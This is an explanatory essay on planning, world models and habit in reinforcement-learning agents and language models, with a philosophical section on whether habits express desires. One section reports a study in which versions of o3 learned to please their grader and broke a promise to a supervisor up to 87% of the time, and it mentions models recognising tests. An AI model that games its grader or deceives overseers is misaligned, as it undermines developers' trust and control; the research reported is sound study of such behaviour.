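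The researchers understood this mechanism well enough to adapt it to a larger board. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but after they multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend routes, it solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

The mechanism also explains why the network tends to choose short routes. A shorter route is usually chosen because its two ends meet sooner, not because the network gives longer routes lower values, as one might expect from the small penalty for each step in training.

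So an agent trained without a model can learn to plan. This one learned by a model-free method, but its choices are not model-free, because it works out where moves lead before making them. It is unclear how common this is. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban network of a different design. But these are all grid games, and the networks' activity is laid out like the board, which probably makes routes easier to learn.

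### When a world model is unavoidable

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that agents competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, however they were trained. In their theorem, a goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences, and its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves every goal up to depth n at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would.

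Someone who knows how the agent would act for each goal can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error of the estimate is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a faulty door in the cheese maze sends a rat that turns left to the cheese junction only 90% of the time. An ideal rat must turn left ten times, and it succeeds by reaching the cheese junction either at most k times or more than k times. Its first action shows which of the two it is aiming for. If k is 8, "more than 8" is the better choice, with a 74% chance of success, but if k is 9, "at most 9" is better, with a 65% chance. An experimenter who sees the rat switch when k reaches 9 can estimate the door's probability at 9/10, or 0.9, without examining the door or the rat's brain.

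When P is 0.9, the error for a perfect agent is at most 0.095 at a depth of 21 and 0.03 at a depth of 201. Even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one, the error at a depth of 201 is at most 0.095. An agent therefore needs accurate information about the world to be competent at long goals, even if it often fails.

The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states stay the same. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions. For agents that act at random, the extended proof requires a failure rate below 50% and gives a less accurate estimate.

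The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. A rat that only has to pick the turn more likely to lead straight to the cheese junction will go left whether left works 90% of the time or 20%, as long as right is worse, so it needs to know which turn is better but not by how much. When goals take more steps, the sizes of the probabilities start to affect which option is best.

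Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is right if it means that such an agent must learn how its world works. But as they note, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. A vast table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, yet an agent that only looked up entries would never predict anything. The Sokoban network does plan, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because the network pursues only one kind of goal.

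### Maps and plans in a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts over many steps, using tools and feedback. Its reinforcement learning is largely model-free. The agent produces text and actions, something scores the result, and training makes well-scored output more likely. Yet these agents write out plans, correct them and finish long tasks. Bush and colleagues cite the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which learned to notice and fix its own mistakes.

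A language model's written plan can be a form of decision-time planning if the model describes what an action would lead to and then uses that description to choose. The model may also have learned a good deal about consequences before any reinforcement learning, because it was first trained to predict text, much of which describes causes and their effects.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for maps and plans in the internal activity of one such agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent moved toward a goal through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It received the complete grid as text and reasoned in writing before each move.

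A nonlinear probe of the model's activity correctly identified about 70% of squares as walls, open squares, the agent or the goal. Its best result was 75.7%, on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39.1%. On average, the decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but they showed walls poorly. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%.

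Another probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once:

| | Before written reasoning | After written reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| Next five moves all correct | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |

Reasoning therefore seems to shift the model's activity from the overall layout and later moves toward the next move. The five-move result is far above random guessing, but random guessing is easy to beat. A probe that detected only the rough direction of the goal would also do so, because agents often take several steps in the same direction.

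Arghal and colleagues also found that, on average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were the best available on the decoded maps. This is weak evidence that the agent used the map, since about 87% were the best available on the real grid. The mistakes are more informative. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, as one would expect if the agent had acted on a slightly mistaken picture of where things were. But an open grid often has two equally good directions, so some of these matches could be coincidental.

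### Information that an agent doesn't use

A probe shows only that a network contains information, which the network may not use to choose its actions. Tolman's late-rewarded rats knew their maze for days before that knowledge affected where they ran. The same objection applies to other studies of language models. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that linear probes could decode from a model's activity whether an action was valid, but this alone doesn't show that the model checks validity before it acts.

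Researchers can answer the objection by changing the information and checking whether behavior changes as predicted. Both Sokoban studies did this successfully. However, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the probes also relied on channels that only correlated with the plan. When they tried to change the network's next move by altering its plan for the agent's own movement, editing the path channels directly worked 53% of the time, but using a probe worked only 21% of the time.

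Arghal and colleagues' study does not yet answer the objection. They replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing it in a single layer, at the positions where their probes had decoded the map, did not change the agent's behavior. Its choices changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. The model uses information about the grid, but perhaps not in the form the probes decoded. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, likewise did not treat a probe as proof of planning. They trained one to predict, after the first sentence of a story, which animal a model would mention in the next, and then intervened on the features it had found. They thought it unlikely that the models were planning in this case.

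In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) showed that language-model agents can hold useful information without acting on it. They tested three models on a simulated shopping site and in small mazes, where an agent could see only the neighboring squares but had a record of those it had seen before. They defined the value of a move in a maze as how close it would bring the agent to the goal, given what the agent had seen so far. Linear probes could decode these values from the models' activity, even when an obstacle made the most direct move the wrong one.

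In 34% to 58% of maze situations, depending on the model, the probe picked out the best move but the agent made a worse one. The agent made the best move when the probe missed it less than 2% of the time. On the shopping site, the probe was right and the agent wrong in about 40% to 44% of cases. Some agents went back and forth between the same squares even though their activity contained the information they needed to get out.

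Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models use this information. Pushing a model's activity in the direction that the probe used to read values had small and inconsistent effects. It worked better to measure how the activity changed when the values changed, for example when a free square became blocked, and then add that change. In mazes, they used a probe to identify the best move and this method to push the model toward it. The weakest model's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, and the other two improved from 58% to 64% and from 59% to 68%. Part of this improvement came from the researchers' controller, which linked values to choices when the models had not reliably done so themselves.

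## Can the devaluation test be run on a machine?

Luo and colleagues' agents contained useful information that they did not act on, so looking inside a network is not enough to determine what goal its actions serve. Experimenters can instead test the machine as psychologists test rats, by changing the value of an outcome and checking whether the machine's choices change.

Parts of this are easier with a machine. Experimenters can copy a trained agent exactly, and they can stop it from learning during the test, which nobody can do with a rat. A full procedure has four steps:

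1. Train an agent on a task with at least two actions that lead to different outcomes, until it reliably chooses one.
2. Make two copies. Away from the task, make the chosen outcome worthless to one copy and an unrelated outcome worthless to the other.
3. Offer the first copy the outcome directly, to check that it now refuses it.
4. Return both copies to the task with their weights frozen and without feedback, and compare their choices.

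Both precautions in the last step matter. If the agent can still learn, it may treat missing feedback as a reward of 0 and lower its cached values. If it still gets feedback, frozen weights may not stop it from learning. Wang and colleagues' network learned through changes in its activity, and a language model can learn from results in the text it is reading.

Freezing can also put an agent at a disadvantage. Dyna plans by changing its stored values, so it can't plan if it is frozen right after learning that the outcome has lost its value. Experimenters should therefore test one copy of the agent immediately and another after a period of replay.

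### What each algorithm should do

Suppose an agent has learned the cheese maze and goes left for cheese instead of right for carrots. In one version of the test, it discovers in another cage that cheese is now worth nothing. In another, the experimenters swap the cheese and the carrots and let the agent discover this at the junctions, but not from the start. Going right is now better in both versions.

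| Agent | First turn after cheese becomes worthless | First turn after the foods swap places |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Left | Left |
| Dyna, before replay | Left | Left |
| Dyna, after enough replay | Right | Right |
| Successor representation | Right | Left |
| MuZero | Probably left | Probably left |
| Planner with a separate reward function | Right | Right |

The agents that turn right in the first version must recognize that the cheese in the cage is the same food as the cheese in the maze. MuZero probably turns left because it predicts rewards, not foods. Only the second version distinguishes an agent that plans from one that uses a successor representation, and *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that early devaluation experiments changed only rewards.

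### Tests on artificial planners

Van Seijen and colleagues came close to this procedure when they tested MuZero on a task in which the better of two goals lost most of its value. Wan and colleagues made that test stricter. They froze the agent when it had experienced the change only in the area around the devalued goal, so it could pass only by working out what the change meant for the rest of the task.

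Of three planners that had learned the original task equally well in a small grid world, only one passed the test. It kept recalculating the values of randomly chosen states, so the drop in value could spread to other states. The second recalculated only the value of the state it was in, so it never revised the values of states it did not visit. The third predicted two steps ahead, but on the assumption that it would keep behaving as it had in training.

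The two failed planners mostly moved back and forth and reached neither goal. An experimenter who counted only visits to the devalued goal would have thought they had passed. It is safer to offer a good alternative and count how often the agent chooses it.

DreamerV2 failed for another reason on a simulated robot arm. When it kept its old experience, its model continued to overestimate the reward at the devalued goal. When the researchers deleted that experience, the model predicted that reward correctly but no longer predicted the rewards elsewhere correctly. PlaNet had similar trouble. Because it searches before it acts, its failure came from planning with a bad model rather than from habit.

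*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes fixing the failure by deleting old experience only from the area where new experience is coming in. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports the same failure in unmodified PlaNet and Dreamer agents and proposes separate models for different parts of the environment.

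Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent may consistently fail a test because it lacks an ability, even if it has the goal. Wan and colleagues checked for this by later training their agents on the whole task with the new rewards. Even after this training, PlaNet and DreamerV2 did badly if they had kept their old experience.

### A design for language-model agents

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a devaluation experiment on a language-model agent to compare two theories of compulsive behavior. Claire Gillan and colleagues had found that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder were more likely than healthy people to keep responding for outcomes they knew were worthless. One theory is that the patients' habits are too strong, and the other is that their goal-directed control is too weak.

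In the proposed experiment, an agent learns from rewards which response to give to each cue. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenters then devalue an outcome, either silently, by setting its reward to 0 in a separate phase, or by telling the agent that it is now worthless. They test the agent without feedback and check whether it knows which response earns which outcome. They also silence the pathway in its network that links cues directly to responses. If the agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the two theories predict different results:

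| | Goal-directed control is too weak | Habits are too strong |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent keeps responding | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Impaired | Intact |
| After silencing the pathway from cue to response | It still keeps responding | It stops |

This is a proposal, and Schulz and Scheuber report no results from it. The silencing step resembles what Manusky and colleagues did in overtrained mice. That step works only if experimenters can distinguish the network's habit pathway from its goal-directed one, which may not be possible in a language model.

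The two ways of devaluing an outcome also make different demands on the agent. If the experimenters tell it that an outcome is worthless, it can read that statement while making its choice and may treat it as an instruction. After silent devaluation, it has to connect what it learned in the separate devaluation phase with what it learned in training.

### When the answer is in the training text

A language model, unlike a rat, can pass or fail the test because its training text describes experiments like this one. Suppose experimenters tell a model that it has pressed a lever 500 times for pellets, and that the pellets now make it ill. It might keep pressing, because its training text describes overtrained rats doing so. It might also stop, because in most stories people don't work for things that make them ill. The model could produce either response as a plausible continuation of the text,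 without having a habit or wanting pellets.

Schulz and Scheuber suggest two ways to check for this. One is to add a "told copy", which reads a description of the training but does not go through it. If the told copy behaves like the trained copy, reading alone could explain the result. If it behaves differently, the experimenters still need to show that the told copy can use such descriptions in another task.

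For experiments that use text to put a model into some state, the other check is to ask models from other developers to predict the result. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a study in which GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read relaxation exercises. They asked three such models how a person would respond, and all three predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 might still have had a state resembling anxiety, but the study could not rule out that it was only predicting how a person would respond.

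They also reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies of machines trained on text had tested and ruled out this explanation. They consider the silencing step the most informative part of their own design because it changes the network without changing the text.

### Language models on the two-step task

Researchers have given language models the two-step task, which can separate planning from cached values but does not make any outcome worthless. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3 the version with spaceships. After a rare flight, GPT-3 was less likely to take the same ship again if it had won and more likely if it had lost, as a planner would be. When they replaced the spaceships with a magic carpet, the effect of wins remained, but the effect of losses was no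 longer statistically significant.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models and found that larger ones made more model-based choices. GPT-4 scored well above the average person. In five models, a prompt to reason step by step raised the score by 65% on average, and a prompt to identify the relevant principles first raised it by 119%.

The models' weights did not change during these tests, so the models must have learned about the rewards from the text of earlier trials. They may have planned, but a sophisticated habit can produce the same choices. So could training on published accounts of the task. Both groups generated new trials, so the models could not have memorized the answers, but they could still have learned from those accounts how a good player behaves.

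*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) examines Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from psychology experiments. Other language models, with no training on those decisions, matched people's choices in the two-step task about as well as Centaur did once they could look up how the task worked. A model can therefore predict what people choose without choosing in the same way, so we can infer little from humanlike choices.

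### Outcomes that models prefer but don't work for

Devaluing an outcome can weaken an action only if the agent was acting to get that outcome. Experimenters can't assume this about a language model, even when its output states a preference for the outcome.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The choices were so consistent that a ranking based on some of them predicted the others with 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

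| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without an instruction to try hard | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer in the prompt | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas instructions to try hard did so in 25. The models were therefore capable of doing better. Harmful outcomes made their work worse, so they did not ignore the outcomes entirely. But they may not have believed that a sponsor would fund anything, so outcomes they had experienced might still motivate them.

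A model that works equally well for outcomes it ranks high and low will probably keep working when one of them loses its value. An experimenter could mistake this for habit, although the outcome had never influenced the model's work. Before devaluing an outcome, experimenters should show that the model works harder, or chooses differently, when that outcome is available.

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a test that could provide an outcome of this kind without describing it in words. While a language model explored a maze, experimenters would push its internal activity in a positive direction when it found gold and in a negative direction when it found mold. They would then stop pushing and see whether it had learned to seek gold. If it had, they could try to devalue the gold by pairing it with the negative push somewhere else.

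### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the consequences of their actions. They were testing whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please the grader, the automated process that scores their output, instead of users or developers. The grader usually rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made the two conflict.

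The researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. The researchers used training instead of a prompt because a model might disbelieve claims in a prompt, or recognize a test and do what it thought the evaluator wanted. They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party.

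In one test, a model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models tested were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

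Both versions learned from the same documents, so the documents alone can't explain why this gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version might have been better at using what it had read, but it is more likely that training made the models more sensitive to the grader in particular. In separate tests of coding style, their responses to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little during training.

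In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, the experiment changed the model's belief about which action earns approval, not its desire for approval, so it is closer to contingency degradation than to devaluation. To devalue approval, experimenters could teach one copy of the model that the grader's scores no longer have any effect, and another that they still do. If the model sought approval for its effects, the first copy should stop trying to please the grader. That copy would continue if it acted out of habit, but it might also continue if it wanted approval for its own sake.

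### What a pass would show

Suppose a language-model agent learned from rewards to work for an outcome, then stopped when experimenters devalued that outcome without telling it, while a copy that was told did not show the same change. This would be good evidence that the agent's action depended on a record of what the action leads to and on the outcome's current value. Psychologists use much the same evidence to say that a rat wants food, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss that evidence just because it came from a machine.

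Passing the test would not show that the agent looked ahead when it chose, since an agent that uses a successor representation, or a Dyna agent that has finished its replay, would also pass. It also would not show that the agent feels anything about the outcome. The result would apply only to the kind of task tested. Højmark and colleagues note the same limit on their own measure, because a model may reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

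The test would also leave unclear what the agent ultimately wanted. The agent might stop working for a devalued outcome because it no longer wants that outcome, or because it expects its grader to approve of stopping. To tell these apart, experimenters would have to teach one copy of the agent that the grader rewards carrying on and another that the grader rewards stopping, then devalue the outcome for both.

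## Can a habit express a desire?

The overtrained rats that Adams studied each earned 500 pellets by pressing a lever. After the pellets had made them ill, the rats refused any that an experimenter offered, but they pressed the lever about as often as rats that still liked the pellets. Philosophers disagree about what desire is, so they also disagree about what such a rat wants as it presses. It might want the pellet, something to eat, or only to press the lever, or it might be pressing without wanting anything.

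### Desire for an outcome

Heyes and Dickinson's criteria support the last answer. An action meets them only if a desire for its outcome helps produce it, and the rat's dislike of the pellets has no effect on its pressing. On Dickinson's view, the pellets helped build the rat's habit, but the habit contains no record of them, so nothing in it could count as a desire for pellets.

*Lecture 02*, Butterfill's (2022) handout for philosophy students, discusses rats that pressed less after devaluation but did not stop. The explanation is that both kinds of process can guide the same action, so a single press before devaluation could have been partly a habit and partly an attempt to get food. Adams's overtrained rat is a clearer case, because devaluation made little difference to its pressing.

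### Is hunger a desire?

In *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, Butlin (2017) denies that the rat's hunger means it presses because it wants to eat. He bases desire on the goal-directed system and separates it sharply from basic drives, such as the drive for food. Part of his evidence comes from incentive learning. Thirst did not make Dickinson and Dawson's rats press more for sugar water unless they had already tried it while thirsty. On this view, a drive changes what an animal finds rewarding, but the animal's desires change only once it has experienced the difference.

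Matthen says in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* that hunger is a desire to eat. He calls it underived, meaning that people don't reason their way to it from a more general desire, such as the desire to be healthy. He defines desire in two ways. Under the first definition, a desire for an outcome is a state that by itself gives someone a reason to bring that outcome about, although other reasons can outweigh it. Animals have motivations instead of reasons. Under the second, a desire makes actions that lead to the desired outcome rewarding, so the animal learns to repeat them.

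Matthen supports the first definition with three versions of the same lunchtime. In one, he notices that he is hungry and eats. In another, he is so absorbed in a difficult paper that he doesn't notice his hunger and doesn't eat. In the third, he notices but puts off eating because he has to attend a student's examination. Hunger therefore seems to work through awareness, and competing reasons can override it without much effort. He contrasts this with habits such as snacking in front of the television, which people can do without paying attention to what prompts them.

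His definitions lead to different conclusions about the rat. Hunger helped train the habit, because eating the pellets satisfied the hunger and so rewarded the presses. But a desire to eat should now motivate the rat to do things that would lead to eating, and pressing this lever would not, because the rat will not eat the pellets it produced.

The thirsty rats are a problem for Matthen, who thinks that much of his account of hunger also applies to thirst. He holds that hunger motivates eating on its own, as when a dog eats the food in its bowl. Yet the rats were thirsty and had learned that pressing brought sugar water, and they still didn't press more for it. Matthen attributes his disagreement with Butlin to a difference over what makes a desire derived, but that difference doesn't explain this result. Perhaps hunger acts directly on eating but only indirectly on learned actions. If so,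 Butlin is right about learned actions such as pressing a lever, though Matthen may still be right about eating food that is already there.

### Desire as a pattern of behavior

Under the most widely held theory of desire, habits can more easily count as expressing desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that, in the theory's simplest version, an organism desires something if it is disposed to act so as to bring it about. The rat is disposed to press, so on this version it wants to press. Since pressing normally produces pellets, the theory might even imply that the rat wants the pellets it refuses to eat.

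This is too broad, because someone can tend to stutter without wanting to. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, although he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Most people would hesitate to say that he wants the radios on, and the rat pressing its lever is in much the same position.

On a more careful version, to desire something is to be ready to do whatever one believes would bring it about. A rat that wanted pellets would then also pull a chain if it knew that the chain produced them. The overtrained rat doesn't want the pellets in this sense, because its habit is only to press the lever, and it turns down pellets it could eat without any work.

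Some philosophers define desires by their function instead. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, and a desire can likewise fail to produce what it is for. Training preserved the rat's habit because pressing brought food, so someone could argue that the habit still has the function of getting food. This may be the best argument for calling the habit itself a desire, but it would apply equally to any response that reward has strengthened, even if the animal had no idea what the response achieved.

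People also expect desire to involve feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who wants tea usually finds the thought of tea pleasant and keeps returning to that thought. *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2017) similarly separates a disposition to try to get something from a genuine attraction to it, and the rat has at most the disposition.

Dennett's theory depends less on what is inside the animal. On his view, something has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them reliably predicts what it does. He calls this the intentional stance. During training, an observer could predict the rat's behavior well by assuming that it wanted pellets and knew how to get them. After the illness, an observer using the same approach would wrongly predict that the rat will leave the lever alone. The observer could say instead that the rat wants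 to press, but that only restates what it does at this lever.

Food rarely becomes sickening overnight, so assuming that a rat wants food will correctly predict its behavior for most of its life. Dennett can therefore say that the rat wants food, and that this description fails when the rat presses a lever for pellets it would refuse to eat.

### Desire as what drives learning

Timothy Schroeder, later with Nomy Arpaly, proposed that to desire something for its own sake is for the brain's reward system to treat it as a reward, where a reward is whatever triggers reinforcement learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, compares the desire to a light bulb with a switch. Perceiving or thinking of the desired thing can flip the switch and turn on a learning signal. The bulb and switch are still there when the light is off, so a person can have a desire while asleep.

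While the rat was learning, pellets tasted better than it expected, which strengthened its tendency to press. On the reward theory, it therefore wanted pellets, or at least their taste. A pellet would no longer strengthen that tendency, so the rat no longer wants one. It still presses because its former desire left pressing with a high cached value. That value is not a desire, because it records past rewards and does not itself make anything a reward.

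It can be hard to tell what the reward system treats as the reward. Schroeder thinks that hunger comes from a standing desire to keep the body's energy in balance. Matthen points out that the rat's reward would then be the return to balance, not the eating. He finds this implausible because food and sweets are clearly rewarding to rats, and blood sugar recovers only some time after a meal.

The theory also implies that a creature unable by nature to move or feel could still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn from reward in the right way. Most people are likely to find this outlandish, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

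Pober accepts that desires belong to the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of it. In one of his examples, Homer loved a certain candy bar as a child. As an adult he buys one, his mouth waters as he unwraps it, and then he finds it far too sweet. His reward system predicted a reward that did not come, so on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory he had not wanted the bar. They could say that he wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it. Pober thinks it is more natural to say that he wanted the bar.

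His main argument is that a desire has to move people to act before they get what they want, whereas the reward system registers received reward only afterward. Expected reward is active in time to cause the action. He therefore proposes that to desire something is for the reward system to expect it to be rewarding.

The two versions differ on Balleine and Dickinson's rats, which had to taste the sugar water again after their illness before they cut back on pressing the lever for it. If the illness had already made the drink unpleasant, Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that the rats had stopped wanting it before they found this out. On Pober's version, they kept wanting it until the taste corrected their expectation, as Homer wanted his candy until he bit into it. Pober's version fits the way people normally talk about disappointment.

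It does not follow that Adams's rat wants its pellets. If its habit is a cached value, seeing the lever still raises its expectation of reward. But Pober also requires the lever to be a cue for pellets specifically, through a real association between the two in the brain. A cached value contains no such association, so the rat would expect reward without expecting it from pellets or anything else in particular.

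### Desires carried forward

A middle position is that a habit carries a desire forward without being one itself. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* describes the brain's habitual system as carrying forward the past value of a reward that has since lost its value. One of the paper's examples is a Londoner who has cached the best route home from work and no longer considers alternatives. Her habit serves a desire she still has, but if she moved house and found herself heading for her old address, it would be carrying forward a desire she had lost.

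The paper also proposes replacing the everyday notion of desire with reward and value. It adopts Daw and colleagues' uncertainty theory of arbitration. On this theory, if the rat's habitual system takes control, the rat presses because that system assigns pressing the highest value. The planner's evaluation is no longer active, so the rat is not acting against a stronger desire. This argument depends on one system taking complete control. If choices mix cached and planned values, as the usual analysis of the two-step task assumes, a desire to avoid the pellets could be active but too weak to stop the pressing.

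Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, thinks that habits preserve past choices and can motivate an action even if the person sees nothing good in it. He contrasts habits with policies. Someone might adopt a policy of running every day to live longer. If they then learn that running is more likely to cause a seizure, it no longer makes sense to run just because that is their policy. Someone else might walk on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to take their mind off work and on Wednesday to escape a family row. By Friday they have a habit of walking every day that doesn't depend on any of these reasons, so it can still make sense of a walk when none of them applies.

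No single desire lies behind the daily walk, which is a problem for the idea that every habit carries a desire forward. The idea fits the rat better, because the rat always pressed for the same kind of pellet. Its habit is therefore more like a policy that remains in place after the reason for it has gone.

Owens also describes a swimmer, Chris, who arrives at a beach where nearly everyone is naked. Chris is proud of his body and sees nothing to gain by staying covered, but he thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps his trunks on. Owens argues that Chris does this intentionally. Chris's earlier choices built the habit, and he would not act on it in this way if he judged that it had no value. By contrast, someone who keeps probing a gap in their teeth with their tongue may never have chosen to do so.

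The rat's early presses were probably something like choices, but it presumably can't judge whether its habits are good, so by this standard its pressing falls short of what Chris does. His case is still relevant to the rat because it suggests that an action can be more than a reflex even without a desire for its outcome.

### The practiced driver

A practiced driver changes gear without thinking about it, but also slows down on ice and takes another road when the usual one is closed. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished mere habit, in which each performance copies the one before, from skill, in which a person adjusts each performance in light of earlier ones. Ryle thought that intelligence requires people to regulate what they do, so he did not consider a well-drilled circus seal intelligent even if it performed perfectly.

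A Q-learner partly meets Ryle's standard because it adjusts after each result. But it can't adjust in advance, as someone driving to work does on hearing that a road is closed. The driver's gear changes express a present desire to get to work safely, because the driver would move differently if the road changed, or would stop the car after deciding to stay home.

Other habits are less responsive. Butterfill cites a study at a movie theater in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate more of it than people with a weak habit, even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it. The people with the strong habit resemble the overtrained rat, although some might have stopped if a friend had asked why they were still eating.

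People with an addiction may know that they would rather not take the drug. On Pober's reading of the neuroscience, addiction makes the reward system consistently overestimate the reward the drug will deliver. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that some of the motivation to take it does not come from desire, and that the person therefore deserves less blame than someone equally motivated by desire alone. If desire consists of expected reward, as Pober believes, this argument fails, though he thinks there are probably other reasons to blame the person less.

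A reasonable test is whether a habit would change if the desire went away, without the person or animal first having to repeat the action and be disappointed. The driver's habits pass this test, but the rat's fails, so its pressing results from a past desire and does not express a present one. A habit can also serve a desire without expressing it. The Londoner's route gets her home every day, but if she would still follow it after moving house, it never depended on her wanting to go there.

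### Inside a Q-learning agent

Suppose a pure Q-learning agent takes the rat's place. The theories would look for different things in it:

| What a desire is | What to look for | In a pure Q-learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| A represented outcome whose current worth guides action | A record of what each action leads to, and of what that is now worth | Absent |
| A disposition to act | A stable tendency to take the action | Present |
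| A readiness to do whatever one believes would work | Beliefs about which actions would bring the outcome about | Absent |
| Whatever makes behavior predictable | Nothing in particular, if the behavior fits | Fits until the outcome changes in value |
| A state that makes something a reward | A representation of that thing that drives learning | Depends on what counts as part of the agent |
| An expectation that something will be rewarding | A cue that raises expected reward, linked to that thing | The cue is present, but not the link |

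The reward theory is the hardest to apply. A rat's brain and body turn the taste of a pellet into a reward, but in a typical program, separate code calculates the reward and passes the agent a number. If that code counts as part of the agent and detects pellets from what the agent senses, then the agent has something that makes pellets rewarding and may qualify as wanting them. If the code belongs to the environment, the agent would have cached values but no desires, because it learns from numbers without representing what they are for.

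The difficulty gets worse if programmers stop all learning once the agent has been trained. The agent goes on choosing exactly as before, but nothing can trigger learning in it anymore, so on Arpaly and Schroeder's definition nothing is a reward for it and it has no desires. The same would be true of a planner that had stopped learning, even though it would still work out how to reach whatever its reward model scored highest. It is hard to believe that switching off learning would remove the planner's desires without changing any of its choices, which is a good reason not to define desire by learning alone.

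## Can a goal be a kind of prediction?

A planner with a separate reward function predicts the results of its actions, but not what they are worth. Some researchers treat the worth of a result as a kind of prediction too, so deciding what to do becomes the same sort of problem as working out what is true.

### Inferring actions from success

One way to treat a goal as a prediction is planning as inference, in which the agent assumes that it has succeeded and then infers which actions would most likely have led to that success. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) credits Hagai Attias with introducing the framework in 2003. Matthew Botvinick and Marc Toussaint presented it to cognitive scientists in 2012.

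Rewards first have to become probabilities. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, defines the probability that an action counts as a success like this:

P(success | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and exp(r) is the number e raised to the power r. A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward can exceed 0. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward meets this condition without changing which action is better.

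Suppose the rat in the cheese maze can go left for cheese worth 4 or right for carrots worth 3. After subtracting 4, the rewards are 0 and −1, and the probabilities of success are 1 and 0.37. If the rat was equally likely to go either way beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

P(left | success) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73

The rat therefore goes left 73% of the time. The rule that turned ship values into choices in the two-step task also gives 73% when β is 1. If every reward were five times as large, the rat would go left 99% of the time, and as rewards grow without limit, the method becomes ordinary reward maximization. The method doesn't need a world model at the moment of choice, because Levine also derives versions of Q-learning, policy-gradient and actor-critic methods from it.

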